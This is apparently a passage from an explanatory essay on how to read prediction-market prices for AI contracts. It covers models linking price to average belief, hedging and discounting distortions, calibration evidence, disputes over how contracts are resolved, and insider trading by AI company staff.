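Some of these markets are tiny. Polymarket's version of the 2026 AGI contract stood at 12 cents in early June, after about $78,000 of trading, according to ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. In late July, on a contract for the best model at the end of December, Google was priced at 12 cents on $1,400 of trading and OpenAI at 9 cents on $194, as listed on Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. The same page showed "Company B" at 50 cents although nobody had traded it. That price was a placeholder but could be mistaken for an even chance.

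### Whose beliefs the price averages

Even in a heavily traded market with a perfect resolution rule, the price can differ from the average trader's estimate. Charles Manski showed how large the gap can be in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). In his model, every trader has the same budget, cares only about expected profit, and stakes the whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced.

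At a price of 14 cents, a dollar buys about 7.1 "yes" shares but only 1.2 "no" shares. The exchange needs equal numbers of both, so only 14% of traders can be buying "yes". These are the traders who put the chance above 14%, but we can't tell from the price how far above. If they are certain of the event and everyone else thinks the chance is just under 14%, the average belief is about 26%. If they put the chance barely above 14% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average is about 2%. In general, at a price *π* the average belief can lie anywhere between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*².

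Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that people don't bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. They considered traders who dislike risk in the way the Kelly rule assumes. Such a trader buys more shares the further the price is from their own estimate, in the quantity

*x* = *w*(*q* − *π*) / [*π*(1 − *π*)]

where *w* is their wealth and *q* is their estimate. Purchases of "yes" and "no" balance when *π* equals the average of everyone's *q*, weighted by wealth.

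The two models can give quite different prices for the same opinions. If 40% of equally rich traders see a 90% chance and the other 60% see a 30% chance, the average belief is 54%. The price would be 54 cents in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model and 40 cents in Manski's. Real traders are probably closer to those in the first model, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that other reasonable attitudes to risk also kept the price fairly near the average belief. The gap was larger where opinions differed widely or the price was near 0 or 1, and both are true of many AI contracts.

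Weighting by wealth also lets one rich trader outweigh many poorer ones. If one trader with $90,000 thinks an event has a 5% chance, and a hundred people with $10,000 between them think it has a 50% chance, the price settles at 9.5 cents. This weighting is sensible if the rich trader earned the money by forecasting well. But the price in a market with a few hundred dollars of trading may reflect one person's mood.

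### Buyers who want the money in one outcome

People may also buy shares that they think are overpriced if the payout would come when they need the money most. Several groups could have this reason to bet on a moratorium on new data centres. Such a moratorium is plausible, since Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* reports that American voters backed almost every state measure to delay or restrict data centres in November 2026.

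Suppose everybody agrees that a moratorium has a 10% chance. The pessimists described earlier would want "yes" shares, which pay out in the scenario they expect to survive. An employee of a neocloud would also want "yes" shares, as insurance against losing their job. A donor to AI safety research might want "no" shares, because they think research is most urgent if construction continues.

By the reasoning in the section on the value of winnings, a trader who values a dollar *m* times as much if the moratorium passes will act like someone whose estimate is 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9):

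| Trader | *m* | Acts as if the chance were |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who expects to live longer under a moratorium | 3 | 25% |
| Neocloud employee | 2 | 18% |
| Someone it doesn't affect | 1 | 10% |
| Donor who thinks money matters most without one | 1/3 | 4% |

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is the average of the last column, weighted by wealth. If pessimists own a fifth of the money in the market and unaffected traders own the rest, "yes" costs 13 cents, although no trader thinks the chance is above 10%. If donors own that fifth instead, "yes" costs about 9 cents.

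The distortion is small here because most of the money belongs to people who don't care about the outcome. Speculators would reduce it further by selling "yes" at 13 cents. It would be larger in a market that mainly attracts people with something at stake. Contracts on extinction or a transformed economy are the most likely to attract them, since those outcomes would affect almost everyone.

The exact rule for when a share pays matters as much to people who buy it as insurance as it does to forecasters. A "yes" share that pays when one county stops issuing permits wouldn't insure a neocloud employee in another state, and that county's decision would hardly change anyone's chance of surviving AI.

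### Contracts that settle years from now

Imagine an event that everyone knows is impossible, and a contract on it that settles in five years. A "no" share will certainly pay $1. But a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay at most

1 / 1.04⁵ = $0.82

for it. If "yes" costs 18 cents, "no" costs 82, and buying it earns no more than a savings account would. At any "yes" price below 18 cents, correcting the error is worse than leaving the money in the bank. A news site could therefore report an 18% chance of something impossible, and no trader would be making a mistake by leaving the price alone.

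The same reasoning applies to events that might happen. Let *p* be the chance that everyone agrees on, and let *D* be the value today of a dollar at settlement, here 0.82. A "yes" share is worth *pD* and a "no" share (1 − *p*)*D*. Together they are worth only 82 cents, but a pair costs $1. The price of "yes" can then sit anywhere between *pD* and 1 − (1 − *p*)*D* without offering anyone a profit:

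| Chance of the event | Range of "yes" prices with no profitable correction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0¢ to 18¢ |
| 10% | 8¢ to 26¢ |
| 50% | 41¢ to 59¢ |
| 90% | 74¢ to 92¢ |

The range is always 18 cents wide, which matters little for an event with a 50% chance but a great deal for a rare one. A price of 18 cents is consistent with any chance from zero to about 22%. A contract on something happening "before 2030" can also pay "yes" buyers as soon as it happens, while "no" buyers must wait until the deadline, which tends to push up the price of "yes".

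Exchanges can shrink the range by paying interest on money tied up in positions. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in 2024, initially at about 4% a year. Interactive Brokers also pays interest on its contracts. Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward in 2025, but only for selected long-dated contracts.

If an exchange pays 3.5% a year on the value of a position and the trader could earn 4% in a savings account, the "no" share has to gain only the missing 0.5% a year. Over five years, the price below which the trader has no reason to bet against an impossible event falls from 18 cents to about 2.5. Interest helps much less if the trader expects 10% a year from the stock market. That price is then 38 cents without interest and 25 cents with 4% interest.

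Kalshi's price of 44 cents for an AGI announcement by the end of 2029 is unlikely to be just a result of the wait for payout. In April 2026 the contract had about 3.7 years left. Even if traders earned no interest on their stakes and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the wait would account for a range of prices less than 14 cents wide. Low prices on long contracts are more suspect, particularly when the exchange or contract pays no interest.

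### How accurate the prices have been

To test whether prices work as probabilities, a researcher can collect every contract that cost about 10 cents and count how many paid out. If about 10% did, those prices were well calibrated. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen ran a test of this kind on a large set of past trades in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before settlement, but that for events further off, contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes too little. This is consistent with the table above, where the middle of the price range is 17 cents for a 10% event and 83 cents for a 90% event. They also found that only traders willing to accept a low rate of return could have profited from the error.

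Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found a similar pattern on Kalshi in *Makers and Takers* (2025), using data on more than 300,000 contracts. Prices became more accurate as settlement approached. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. If the "bubble" contract at 6 cents had been typical of that group, its real chance of paying out would have been nearer 2% or 3%. But the group covers all subjects, and cheap contracts on football matches may not resemble those on a financial crisis.

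The evidence on AI is much thinner. *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that traders were right about the direction of Nvidia's shares nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets, and then missed the fall in October 2026. A hit rate alone can't show whether the prices were well calibrated, and one bad month would be unsurprising either way. Traders were well calibrated if the favourites cost 79 cents on average, but badly overconfident if they cost 95 cents.

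Checking whether the prices of AGI contracts are accurate will take a long time. It takes roughly 150 independent contracts to tell whether the events they cover happen 10% of the time or 5%, and contracts that settle years ahead are few and mostly depend on the same developments. OpenAI did not announce AGI in 2025, which counts as one observation no matter how many people traded on it.

### Who decides the outcome

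Kalshi's staff settle its contracts. Polymarket settles many of its contracts, including the one on AGI, through UMA, a cryptocurrency project. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, which they lose if the proposal proves wrong. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the proposal stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, owners of UMA's tokens vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters may also own shares in the contract they are voting on.

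In June 2026 this process stalled over a contract on a peace deal with Iran, on which people had traded $345 million. An interim agreement had been reached, but the contract required a "permanent" peace, and traders couldn't agree whether the agreement qualified, as Dina (2026) described in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. Everyone could read the agreement, but they disagreed about the word "permanent", which had probably looked clear to whoever wrote the rule.

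The wording "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" is more open to dispute. An OpenAI executive might tell an interviewer that the company's latest model is AGI "by most people's definition". Holders of "yes" shares could have argued that this counted under Polymarket's 2025 rule, which allowed for an official representative and for a consensus of credible reporting. Kalshi names only OpenAI as a source, so its judge might want a statement from the company. Two contracts with nearly the same title could then settle differently. ClearMarket notes that Polymarket's contract for 2026 cites several sources but doesn't specify which has priority if they conflict.

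A trader therefore has to forecast how the judge will rule as well as what the company will do. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a formal announcement and a 20% chance of an ambiguous remark, which the judge would accept 40% of the time. A "Yes" share is then worth 4 + 8 = 12 cents, and two-thirds of that value comes from the chance that the judge accepts an ambiguous remark. More trading won't remove this part of the price, because better information about AI doesn't help to predict the judge's ruling.

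### Trading on inside knowledge

Some people know the answer to a market's question before it becomes public. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

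Anyone can see Polymarket's transactions, though not who made them. The data firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events related to OpenAI. In the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of more than $309,000. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, another new account made over $16,000 by betting that he would return, and then stopped trading.

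Something similar happened at Nvidia three years later, when sixteen newly funded accounts made about $350,000 by betting that Huang would return as chief executive, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps. Public records confirm individual trades, but The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang's Nvidia Return* (2026) adds that they don't prove anyone had inside information. Analysts look for new accounts that won large bets, but some lucky guessers open new accounts too. Counting the similar accounts that lost money would be a fairer test.

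Shortly before the dismissal, OpenAI had changed its policy to explicitly ban staff from using confidential information on sites like Polymarket and Kalshi. Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and others for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), and few had such a rule. Google declined to comment on bets that appeared to anticipate its list of the year's most popular searches.

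US commodities law lets traders use their own information, as a farmer does when hedging a crop, but it bans trading on information taken in breach of a duty to someone else. An engineer who has promised to keep a release date secret would normally have such a duty. Kalshi's rules also ban insider trading. According to Tech Times, early in 2026 Kalshi reported suspicious trading to the CFTC, and it suspended an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast and fined the employee over $20,000.

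By that October, federal regulators and the states were in open conflict over prediction markets. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued that month that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket's position has been less consistent. The encyclopedia entry in Omni cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company paid to promote posts explaining how to use inside information on its site.

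Some economists would let insiders trade. Robin Hanson, whose "idea futures" appeared earlier, has argued that if a market's purpose is to produce accurate forecasts, the most useful trades come from the people who know most. An engineer who buys "yes" at 40 cents because she knows the launch is tomorrow pushes the price up, which gives everyone who reads it a more accurate forecast.

The reply is that insiders take their profits from other traders, who will eventually leave. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of going ahead, a tenth of the traders know whether it will, and the rest buy "yes" or "no" at random. Then 55% of orders will be for "yes" if the launch is going ahead, and 45% if it isn't. A dealer who receives an order for "yes" should therefore raise their estimate to 55%. To avoid losing money, the dealer has to sell "yes" at 55 cents and buy it at 45. If half of the traders are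 insiders, the prices become 75 and 25. An ordinary trader would then lose an average of 25 cents per share, and few would keep trading. Once they have gone, the insiders have nobody to profit from and the price stops moving.

The benefit to forecasters also depends on when insiders trade. The accounts that anticipated OpenAI's browser placed their bets hours before the launch, so at best they gave everyone else a few hours' notice. An employee might also delay a launch, or influence the wording of an announcement, to win a bet. And when insiders' trades move the price, they reveal secret information to competitors, so employers have a reason to forbid such trades even if forecasters would welcome them.

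Staff at AI companies have less of an advantage on longer-term questions about AI. An OpenAI engineer may know next week's release date and whether the company is drafting a statement about AGI, but doesn't know whether it will have built AGI by 2029. A contract on that question would also tie up their money for years.
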